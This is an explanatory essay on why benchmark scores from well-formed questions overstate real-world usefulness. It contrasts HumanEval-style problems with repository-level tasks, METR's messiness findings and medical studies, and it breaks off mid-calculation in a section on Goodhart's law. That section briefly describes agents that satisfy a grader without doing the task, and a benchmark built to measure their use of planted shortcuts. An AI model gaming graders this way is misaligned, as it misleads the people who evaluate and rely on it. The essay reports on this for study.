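# Why benchmarks built from well-formed questions can mislead about real-world usefulness, and how repository-level tasks respond

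## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grader, a procedure that decides whether each answer is correct. The grader may check answers against a stored key, run the system's code, or use a second model to compare two texts. Researchers and developers use benchmarks to give AI systems comparable scores, usually the share of tasks each system gets right.

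Benchmarks for machine learning took their modern form in the late 1980s. DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, had paid for years of work on problems such as translation and object recognition and needed to know whether any of it had made progress. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the agency set concrete problems, published data for building systems, and judged the results on data that the builders had not seen. Scores are now used well beyond research. Company heads quote their model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions at college level, when they address shareholders, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks also guide decisions about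 which models to deploy and inform policy and regulation.

### Two well-formed questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 exam questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. One question describes a small paired bone in a hummingbird's tail, names the muscle it belongs to, and asks how many paired tendons the bone supports. The fact is obscure, but the question is clear. The organisers required questions to be precise, unambiguous and solvable, with short answers that a grader could easily verify, and they prohibited open-ended questions and subjective interpretation.

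A programming benchmark can have the same character. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because the public code used to train their models already contained solutions to many existing ones. In one problem, the model must write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. The description includes worked examples, one of which gives the result 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1. This example makes clear that positions are counted from zero, as is standard in Python, so 5 and 7 are in even positions. A reader who counted from one would get 1. The grader runs the function on prepared tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and accepts it only if it passes them all.

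Both items are well-formed questions, meaning self-contained tasks with one checkable answer. Each gives a competent person enough information to understand what the questioner wants, but not the knowledge being tested, such as the facts about hummingbird tendons. No other file, colleague or earlier decision affects the answer. Many different programs can solve the list problem, but they must all produce the same results. The model normally has one attempt, with no chance to ask a clarifying question or revise its answer after seeing a result.

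Chen and colleagues did also measure repeated attempts. Their metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If a model produces *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* attempts contains only failures. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. The second figure presupposes somebody who already holds the tests and can pick out the working attempt, and a programmer who accepts a suggestion from a coding tool is seldom in that position.

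### From a score to a claim about usefulness

Benchmark designers write tasks to represent a kind of ability, a grader marks a model's answers, and the score is the average of those marks. A leaderboard, a public table of results, lists that score beside those of other models. A reader deciding whether to use a model at work then concludes that the one at the top will be useful.

Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. The tasks may omit what makes the work hard, and the grader may make mistakes. Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. Leaderboards are also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it.

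Freiesleben and Zezulka express the logic as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measured performance M of a set of models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. How much one must assume depends on the claim, and people draw at least three different claims from the same score.

The most modest inference from benchmark scores is that model A is better than model B. Benchmarks have supported this inference well, at least in the older field of image recognition. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the leading image benchmark of the 2010s, by the original recipe, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks for this reason, but also explains why rankings of language models are less reliable. Developers train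 these models on huge and largely unknown collections of web text, so a worse model may rank higher because it "simply crammed better for the test". When rankings combine many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the leaders.

Differences between scores can also be due to chance. Suppose that two models solve 90% and 92% of HumanEval, a gap of about three problems. If we treat the 164 problems as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of a score *s* on *n* problems is √(s(1 − s)/n), a little over two percentage points for each model. If the two scores were independent, they would have to differ by about six points before chance became an unlikely explanation. (Both models face the same problems, so a paired comparison usually gives a narrower margin.) Near the top of the scale, the gaps between models are often this small. Akhtar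 and colleagues compared the distance between the best and fifth-best scores on 60 benchmarks with the expected error in that distance. They found that nearly half showed saturation, meaning that top scores are so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates models, and they name HumanEval as an example. MMLU is also saturated. Leading models score above 90% on it, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

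A claim that a model has reached a given level, such as 90% accuracy or "graduate level", needs more support, because the number has to hold outside the test. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also analysed 22 models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found only a weak relation between the difficulty the question writers had assigned and the difficulty for the models. A person who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones, but a model may not, so a score on graduate-level questions may not mean that it has a graduate's ability.

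The third claim, that the model will be useful in a job, is about a decision. It depends on the consequences of mistakes, how long it takes to find them, and what else the job involves. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that even a sound interpretation of a score does not by itself justify acting on it. *Humanity's Last Exam* similarly states that a high score on its benchmark would demonstrate expert performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not alone suggest that a model could do research autonomously. NIST's draft guidance from January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

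### A bug report from filing to merge

Programming work outside a benchmark has more stages than the list problem. For example, suppose volunteers maintain a free program that adds up the hours in time sheets. The project's repository contains its files and their change history. One user, a nurse, files an issue (a bug report or feature request) that reads, "My night shift shows as minus 16 hours." The report includes no file name, shift times or hint of the cause.

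A developer tries a few shifts and finds that the program subtracts the start from the end, so a shift from 22:00 to 06:00 comes out as −16 hours. She writes a patch, a set of line-by-line edits to the codebase, which adds 24 hours whenever the end is earlier than the start. She also writes a test, a short piece of code that runs the program and compares the result with an expected value, in this case 8 hours for the shift from 22:00 to 06:00. This is a fail-to-pass test, because it fails before the correct fix and passes after it. The project already has regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works, for instance that a shift from 09:00 to 17:00 gives 8 hours.

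The developer submits her patch for review as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the developers who decide which pull requests to accept, reads it and remembers that the monthly summary does the same subtraction in another file. The developer corrects that file as well, and the maintainer merges the patch into the project. A patch is mergeable if it is good enough for a maintainer to accept, and her first version was not, even though it passed every test.

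A benchmark author can turn this episode into a repository-level task, which requires changing an existing codebase rather than writing an isolated piece of code. The model receives the nurse's issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and the tests determine whether its solution passes. The human-written fix that the project accepted becomes the reference patch, also called the gold patch. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built such a benchmark from real projects because existing coding benchmarks mostly involved self-contained problems with solutions of a few lines. Models now usually attempt these tasks as agents, working in steps with tools such as a file editor and a command line. The software that supplies those tools and runs the model as an agent is called the harness.

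The invented case also shows how a grader can err. A careless patch that returned 8 for every negative result would pass the new test but give the wrong total for a six-hour night. Accepting a wrong or incomplete solution like this is called a false pass. If the test instead called a new helper function by the name the developer happened to choose, a correct patch that used another name would be rejected, which is a false failure.

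### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability a benchmark is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models by dividing a benchmark study into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. The score is good evidence for a claim about arithmetic word problems, but a claim about logical reasoning in general needs further argument.

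A benchmark's tasks can misrepresent the ability it is meant to measure in ways that are easy to overlook. Exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that borrows their questions gives little evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers. A score can also depend on a skill that the benchmark wasn't meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model.

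Their review, published in November 2025, began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened titles and abstracts for articles that introduced a new benchmark for text or images, which left 522. When checked against human judgement on 50 articles, the model found 89% of the relevant ones, and 80% of those it selected were relevant. Then 29 experts reviewed the 522, kept 445, and coded each with a common questionnaire about the four elements.

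Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to meet a user's request, while 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Most (81.3%) scored answers at least partly by exact matching. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most of the articles don't help readers judge whether a two-point lead could be due to chance. Only 53.4% presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, meaning that its scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure.

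The figure for real-world tasks is less reliable than the others. When pairs of reviewers independently coded 46 articles, the questionnaire item they agreed on least was how closely a task resembled real use, with matching answers in only 31.7% of cases. On a separate item, reviewers marked 119 benchmarks as realistic, far more than a tenth of the total. They found only 23 that compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. This last count is perhaps the most relevant to claims about usefulness, because such a comparison directly tests whether a score carries over. The sample may also miss influential benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

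Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 single-turn benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measure different things, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. A broad ability that raises every score would produce the same pattern, so the finding does not make the reasoning benchmarks worthless, but it does make their labels a poor guide to what a high score reflects. The mismatch is more serious for BBQ, a test of social bias. Accuracy on BBQ ranked models more as reasoning benchmarks did than as other bias benchmarks did, and BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report with a new commercial model. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or score format also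 agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject.

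## What well-formed questions leave out of real work

### One fault, written up twice

The bug in the time-sheet program would make a good well-formed question. The text might run: write a function that takes the start and end of a shift, as whole hours on a 24-hour clock, and returns the length of the shift. A shift can run past midnight but always lasts less than 24 hours. A start of 9 and an end of 17 should give 8, and so should a start of 22 and an end of 6. One line is enough:

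length = (end − start) mod 24

Here "mod 24" means the remainder after dividing by 24, which is always between 0 and 23, so the night shift's −16 becomes 8. A programmer who knows the operation can solve the problem in a minute, and a grader can check the answer with a handful of tests.

In the project, the developer starts from the nurse's complaint about minus 16 hours. Suppose the developer finds the subtraction and replaces it with the line above, so that the night shift now shows 8 hours. Suppose also that the payroll clerk has for years cancelled mistaken entries by adding the same shift with its times swapped. An entry from 9 to 17 counted as 8 hours and the swapped entry as −8, so the two cancelled out. With the new line, the swapped entry counts as 16, and a shift that nobody worked adds 24 hours to someone's pay. The patch that the maintainer merged in the earlier version of the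 story would fail in the same way. The developer also has to handle the night in spring when the clocks go forward and a shift from 22:00 to 06:00 lasts seven hours. Whether the hospital pays for seven or eight depends on its contracts, and the answer isn't in the repository.

Both versions involve the same arithmetic, but whoever wrote the function question had done most of the job before the model started.

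### The steps the question's author has already taken

Somebody has to notice that something is wrong and decide what kind of problem it is. The nurse might have mistyped her hours, or the screen might have been wrong and the payslip right. The function question removes both steps by stating that the function "returns the length of the shift". Framing a problem still gives strong models trouble. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model completed some software tasks that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise.

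The function question also fits on a screen, and every word of it matters. A repository may hold thousands of files unrelated to a given bug, and the clerk's habit may appear only in an old discussion thread. In the METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read records of agents at work and found that the agents often failed to look for information they needed. In one task, the instructions pointed the agent to a file documenting an API, the set of commands through which one program controls another. Agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error. The models in that paper date from early 2025 or before.

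Some requirements are never written down. The nurse had never heard of the clerk's corrections, so she did not ask the developer to leave them alone. A well-formed question cannot depend on an unwritten requirement like this, because the grader would then reject answers that the text allows. Kwa and colleagues describe a request to train a good small AI model. An agent could meet every target in the request with a useless model that takes a minute to produce each fragment of a word. Models have become better at inferring what people ordinarily intend, though. On a task that involved finding the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o in one run considered only buildings completed in that year, while the later o1-preview included older ones.

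A standalone function can be written without regard to other code, whereas a patch must use the project's own helper functions, follow its conventions and leave everything else working. Knowing the codebase helps a great deal. When METR timed people fixing issues in its own internal software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Even correct code may not fit the project. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that on 18 real tasks, developers often could not have used agents' working code without changing it.

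The model can see what a right answer looks like from the worked examples in the function question, but the developer working on the project has to decide that herself before she can write a test. The agents that Kwa and colleagues studied often struggled to tell whether a solution was correct when they had no tests or answer checker to run. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function, with a penalty for each probe.

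Finally, work involves other people, who may be the only ones who know whether the hospital pays for seven hours or eight, or whether another way of cancelling entries would suit the clerk. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) argued that existing benchmarks did not test agents on talking to users or following a particular business's rules. In their benchmark, a language model plays a customer, the agent has a set of tools and a written policy, and the grader checks whether the database ends in the correct state. They also introduced pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, as a stricter counterpart to pass@k, the probability that at least one does. Pass^k is more relevant to a company that answers the same kind of request thousands of times a day. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is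 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99%, but the chance that all four succeed is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

Repository-level tasks restore part of this list. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators checked. The model must find the code to change and fit its patch to the code around it, which helps explain why scores on SWE-bench started so far below those on HumanEval. But a user has already noticed the problem, and the model cannot ask that user anything. The annotators also filtered out issues without a clear scope, so Brand and Denain conclude that the remaining ones are tidier than most engineers' daily work.

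### Professional exams and the utility problem

These omissions became a subject of public argument in 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They suspected that the training data included some exam questions, but they thought there was a deeper problem even if it didn't.

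Lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, but examiners rely on the fact that a person who can answer them has usually acquired other abilities along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this doesn't hold for a language model, which has read so many similar questions that it can get by with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. A test with good construct validity for people may therefore have little for models. They added that the bar exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge, where language models are strongest, and too little to practical skills.

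Later scrutiny of the bar result supported the point about practical skills. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* reports that Eric Martínez, an MIT researcher, found that the top-10% figure may have compared GPT-4 with people who had already failed the exam at least once. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez said that GPT-4 did particularly badly on the essays compared with practising lawyers. He thought the essays were closer to a lawyer's daily work than the rest of the exam.

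The claim about shallow reasoning has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a business-school test question that fooled an earlier version of ChatGPT when its details were changed in a way that would not fool a person. A reader who retried it with GPT-4 reported a correct answer every time. Better models can overcome that kind of weakness, but they don't change what an exam contains. Exams remain a common source of benchmark questions. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks in their review drew on human exams or other existing material.

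Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals who use AI tools in their jobs, starting with close observation, because even figures from real use can mislead. Microsoft had reported that 40% of the code checked in by users of its Copilot assistant was AI-generated and unmodified. But much business code is templates that programmers would otherwise copy and paste. If Copilot was mostly writing these, it was saving very little time.

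By 2025, models had become far stronger. In his essay *The Second Half*, published that year, Shunyu Yao, the lead developer of τ-bench, observed that AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go, outscored most people on the bar exam and reached gold-medal level at the international olympiads in mathematics and programming, yet "the world hasn't changed much" by economic measures. He called this the utility problem. When a model masters an exam, he wrote, researchers tend to respond with a harder one because they seldom question the basic set-up they have inherited.

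Yao singled out two features of that set-up. The first is that the model works autonomously: it receives a task, completes it alone and gets a mark, whereas a customer who contacts a help desk expects a conversation. The second is that tasks are treated as independent. A benchmark with 500 tasks runs each one from a fresh start and averages the results. An engineer at Google gets better at fixing issues in a codebase as she learns her way around it, but an agent in such a test may fix dozens of issues in one repository and carry nothing it learned from one to the next. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how well an agent learns on the job.

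The essay's economic evidence only weakly supports this diagnosis. National output would respond slowly even to a very useful technology, because firms need time to buy it, reorganise around it and work out where they can trust it. So the lack of a visible effect in early 2025 does not show that benchmarks were measuring the wrong thing. But the two assumptions concern how people build benchmarks, so anyone can check them without looking at GDP.

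### How much messiness costs

METR has tried to put a number on the difference between tidy tasks and untidy ones. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and estimated how long each took a skilled person. The paper is best known for its "time horizon", the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. They then took the longer tasks, those above about a minute, and scored each for messiness by counting how many of 16 properties it had. The properties include:

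- the task comes from real life, and nobody has simplified it;
- the agent must seek out information it could not know in advance;
- the task provides no way to check an answer along the way;
- a mistake can do permanent damage;
- the environment changes even if the agent does nothing;
- the instructions do not fully explain how the result will be scored.

Agents did worse on tasks with more of these properties than the tasks' length alone would predict. On the largest group of tasks, each additional point of messiness reduced the average success rate by roughly 8.1%, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

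Most of METR's tasks were fairly clean, averaging 3.2 points out of 16, with none above 8. On the same scale, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The 8.1% figure therefore comes from the lower half of the scale, and nobody knows whether the penalty stays the same, grows or levels off in the upper half, where much professional work may lie.

The measured penalty may also be too large. The researchers chose properties that they expected to trouble the models of the day, which made them more likely to find an effect. Messiness that makes a task harder for people also doesn't necessarily make it harder for a model. In one experiment, the researchers took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the names of files and folders with meaningless ones, and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People needed 53 minutes instead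 of 24, but the model o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", the phrase in the question, found nothing because the document used the name "ARA report", and then guessed. Without that phrase, it searched more widely and found the right document more often.

Models did worse on messier tasks at any given time, but they improved on them about as fast as on cleaner ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the cleaner half and the messier half. These similar gains weaken the case that messiness is a permanent barrier.

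METR has since become more explicit about the limits of its tasks. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors writes that the tasks differ from real work in that they need little background knowledge, are well defined, and involve no back-and-forth with a person. For that reason, the author writes, there is no right answer to what a three-year time horizon would mean. It might describe an AI that could do three years of a human's work with a manager's usual feedback, or one that needed no manager at all. In a March analysis, METR (2026) named the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates. About 230 tasks covered lengths from one second to over 20 hours, and how messy the tasks of a given length happened to be could affect the result. In the explanatory notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR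 calls its tasks much "cleaner" than economically valuable labour and gives this as a reason why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

In November 2026 METR released new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

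Training is one likely cause. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces whatever scored well. This works well where a program can do the scoring, as in coding and mathematics, and less well where success is vague or takes months to confirm. As the METR note from January explains, any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, so designers who want gradable tasks that do not overstate the models' abilities have to make them more realistic than the ones companies train on. Some researchers have instead given up automatic grading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has welcomed a collaboration named CRUX, which runs evaluations in real settings where nobody can specify success neatly in advance.

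### Medicine, with and without the patient

Medicine is a useful second case because software is an unusual profession, in that so much of it is written down and a computer can run the result. Medical exam questions closely resemble the function question. A paragraph gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results, leaves out most irrelevant detail, and asks for the diagnosis. Language models answer such questions very well.

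*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) tested whether people who need medical knowledge can get it from language models. A University of Oxford team led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each had help from a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

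Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People working with the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. On both measures, they did no better than the group without a model.

In the conversations, participants often left out important symptoms because they did not know which ones mattered. The models often suggested a relevant condition among several others, and the participants failed to pick it out. Participants had to decide what to mention and how to interpret the reply, while an exam question requires neither decision. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, but the results did not predict how real people would fare. Benchmarks such as τ-bench,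 which rely on simulated users, may have the same problem.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and people with real chest pain might describe it more fully. The models are also old, and a newer one might ask better questions unprompted, which would narrow the gap even if users behaved the same way.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) gives reason to take that possibility seriously. In the study, published in *Science*, the company's system MAI-DxO and the generalist physicians compared with it had to ask questions and order tests instead of receiving the whole case at the start. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

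MAI-DxO led by a wide margin even when it had to gather the information itself, which suggests that models don't look good on medical exams merely because the exams supply it. When a benchmark omits a step, it leaves the model's ability at that step untested, and the model may turn out to be good at it. The study does not contradict the Oxford result, because the two restored different parts of a doctor's work. At Oxford, ordinary people had to put symptoms into words and decide whether to believe the answer, while Microsoft simulated its cases and left out both tasks. The Microsoft study is therefore more relevant to a hospital that wants a second opinion for its physicians, and the Oxford study is more relevant to a health service that plans to offer the public a chatbot.

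### If all the scores rise together

One good reply to most of these objections is that scores on different benchmarks rise together. A model that leads on science questions tends to lead on mathematics and programming too, and newer models beat older ones on nearly everything. If one broad ability explains all these results, a cheap benchmark of well-formed questions measures it as well as an expensive realistic one.

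Psychologists met the same pattern in human test scores and described it with a latent-factor model. The word "latent" means that nobody observes the factor directly and researchers infer it from the scores. In its simplest form, the score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is

sᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here μⱼ is the average score on the benchmark, θᵢ is the model's general ability, and the loading λⱼ measures how strongly the benchmark responds to that ability. The last term, εᵢⱼ, covers everything else, including special skills, luck and grading errors. If every loading is positive, models with a high θ do well on every benchmark. When scores and abilities are on a standard scale and the leftover terms are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 correlate at 0.81. If one has a loading of only 0.5, the correlation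 drops to 0.45.

The data do contain a strong common factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked for the patterns that best summarise many models' scores on many benchmarks. The main pattern was a general capability that raises nearly all the scores. The second was much smaller and separated models that were good at agentic tasks, but weaker at mathematics and at understanding images, from models with the opposite profile. Epoch AI named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong on it. So the objection is largely right about the general trend, but the biggest departure from that trend is related to the kind of task, and agentic tasks are the closest to a programmer's work.

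It is less clear what the common factor is. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis released as a paper in February 2026, argues that the factor is often little more than a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on almost every test, so a latent-factor model, which uses only scores, will confuse size with ability. Another method, which computer scientists use to forecast scores, accounts for size and scale but ignores measurement error, so it overfits to the benchmarks used. Kearns combines the two in a "structured capabilities" model, where size influences a language model's capabilities, and the capabilities influence its scores, with some error. On a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of mostly freely available models, this approach fitted the data better than the latent-factor model, and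 the dominant factor that tracked size disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than the forecasting method.

A comparison that runs from tiny models to huge ones will show high correlations, just as height and reading skill correlate strongly across a whole primary school but much less within a single class. A company that wants a coding assistant usually chooses among a few leading models of similar strength, so the correlation across all models overstates how useful a question benchmark is for that choice. The analysis by Kearns also covers only question benchmarks, so it cannot show how well any of them predicts performance on work in a real repository.

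Suppose, though, that the objection is entirely right and a single ability determines everything. A question score still would not reveal how often a model succeeds at real work. A standard formula from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school tests, makes this easy to see. The probability that model *i* succeeds on item *j* is

Pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))),

where *b* is the difficulty of the item and *a* says how sharply success depends on ability. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues used a close relative of this formula for their time horizons, with the logarithm of human working time as the measure of difficulty.

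The table compares two invented models, A with an ability of 2 and B with an ability of 3, and *a* is 1 throughout. It shows how often each model would succeed on benchmark questions with a difficulty of 0 and on real work of two possible difficulties.

| Type of task | Difficulty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 0 | 88% | 95% |
| Real work, if moderately harder | 2 | 50% | 73% |
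| Real work, if much harder | 6 | 2% | 5% |

The benchmark ranks the models correctly in every row. But scores of 88% and 95% fit both lower rows equally well, and whether either model is worth using depends on which row applies. If checking an attempt takes ten minutes and a successful attempt saves an hour, Model B saves about 34 minutes per task on average when the work is moderately harder, but wastes about seven when it is much harder. More benchmark questions cannot show which row applies, because they only make the estimate of ability more precise. Somebody has to try the models on a sample of the real work to learn its difficulty.

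In METR's results, messier tasks had lower success rates but the same upward trend. The gaps across subjects are even larger. METR's January note reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR found similar exponential growth in the various fields it examined, so checking only whether scores rise together would miss these differences in level.

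Human effort is also an unreliable guide to the difficulty that the questions leave out. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate, although better-paid jobs presumably take people longer. When real work requires a skill that the questions don't test, a benchmark can even rank models in the wrong order. If Model B is bad at asking users what they want, and this lowers its effective ability on moderately harder work from 3 to 1.5, its success rate on that work falls from 73% to 38%, below the 50% of Model A, which has the lower benchmark score.

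## How competition for leaderboard places inflates scores

Developers work to raise their models' benchmark scores because a high place on a leaderboard attracts customers, investors and press coverage. Some of this work makes a model more useful and some only raises its score, but readers can't tell from the leaderboard how much each kind contributed.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, reprinted in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once officials rely on it "for control purposes". This is now known as Goodhart's law. For example, a measure of the money supply may predict inflation well until a central bank sets targets for it and banks find ways to lend that the measure leaves out.

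*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the psychologist Donald Campbell with first arguing that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the temptation to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples is close to AI benchmarking. Schools in Texarkana, in the US, hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and paid them by the gain in each child's test score. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test and defended this by saying that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test. Most people found this scandalous, but Campbell noted that they still disagreed about coaching children on similar questions from other tests.

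The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree, which became less useful for telling students apart as more of them were expected to get one. Most of the evidence about benchmarks supports a weaker claim, that a score that becomes a target usually loses some, but not all, of its value as a measure.

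### Four ways to lose the connection

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people tend to lump together. In each, someone pursues a goal, such as a useful model, by relying on a proxy for it, such as a benchmark score.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise, since selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest are not the best players. Similarly, the model at the top of a leaderboard is probably good and probably also lucky, so it will tend to do a little worse on the next test. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because no proxy is exact.

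*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy reaches values at which its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among models that solve between 20% and 80% of HumanEval, a higher score may be a good sign of programming ability. Between 97% and 99%, most of the remaining failures could come from ambiguous problems or faulty tests, and a model might gain those two points by matching the grader's quirks.

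*Causal* Goodhart occurs when somebody changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of answers as an example. Longer answers may be better on average because a well-informed answer has more to include. Training a model to write longer answers adds words without adding information, but the score still rises if the grader favours long answers.

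*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. The organisers of a benchmark want to find the best model, while each developer wants its own model to come first. The Texarkana contractors were in the same position. A model can also be the adversary, for instance when an agent satisfies the grader without doing the task. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered its models too weak for such strategies but warned that later models might be capable of them. By August 2026, *BAITBENCH* was planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to measure how agents respond to them.

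The damage this pressure does depends on how large the gap between the measure and the goal can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that if the gap has a heavy enough tail, meaning that very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher stops helping (a "weak" Goodhart's law) or does active harm (a "strong" one). The random error in an average of thousands of votes has a thin tail, but the gap between what voters like and what is useful may have a heavy one.

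### The best of several attempts

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that a developer makes *N* variants of a model, all equally able, tests each once, and publishes only the highest score. The score of variant *i* is

xᵢ = θ + s·zᵢ,

where θ is the shared ability in leaderboard points, *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, and each zᵢ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. The best score is therefore θ plus *s* times the largest of the draws.

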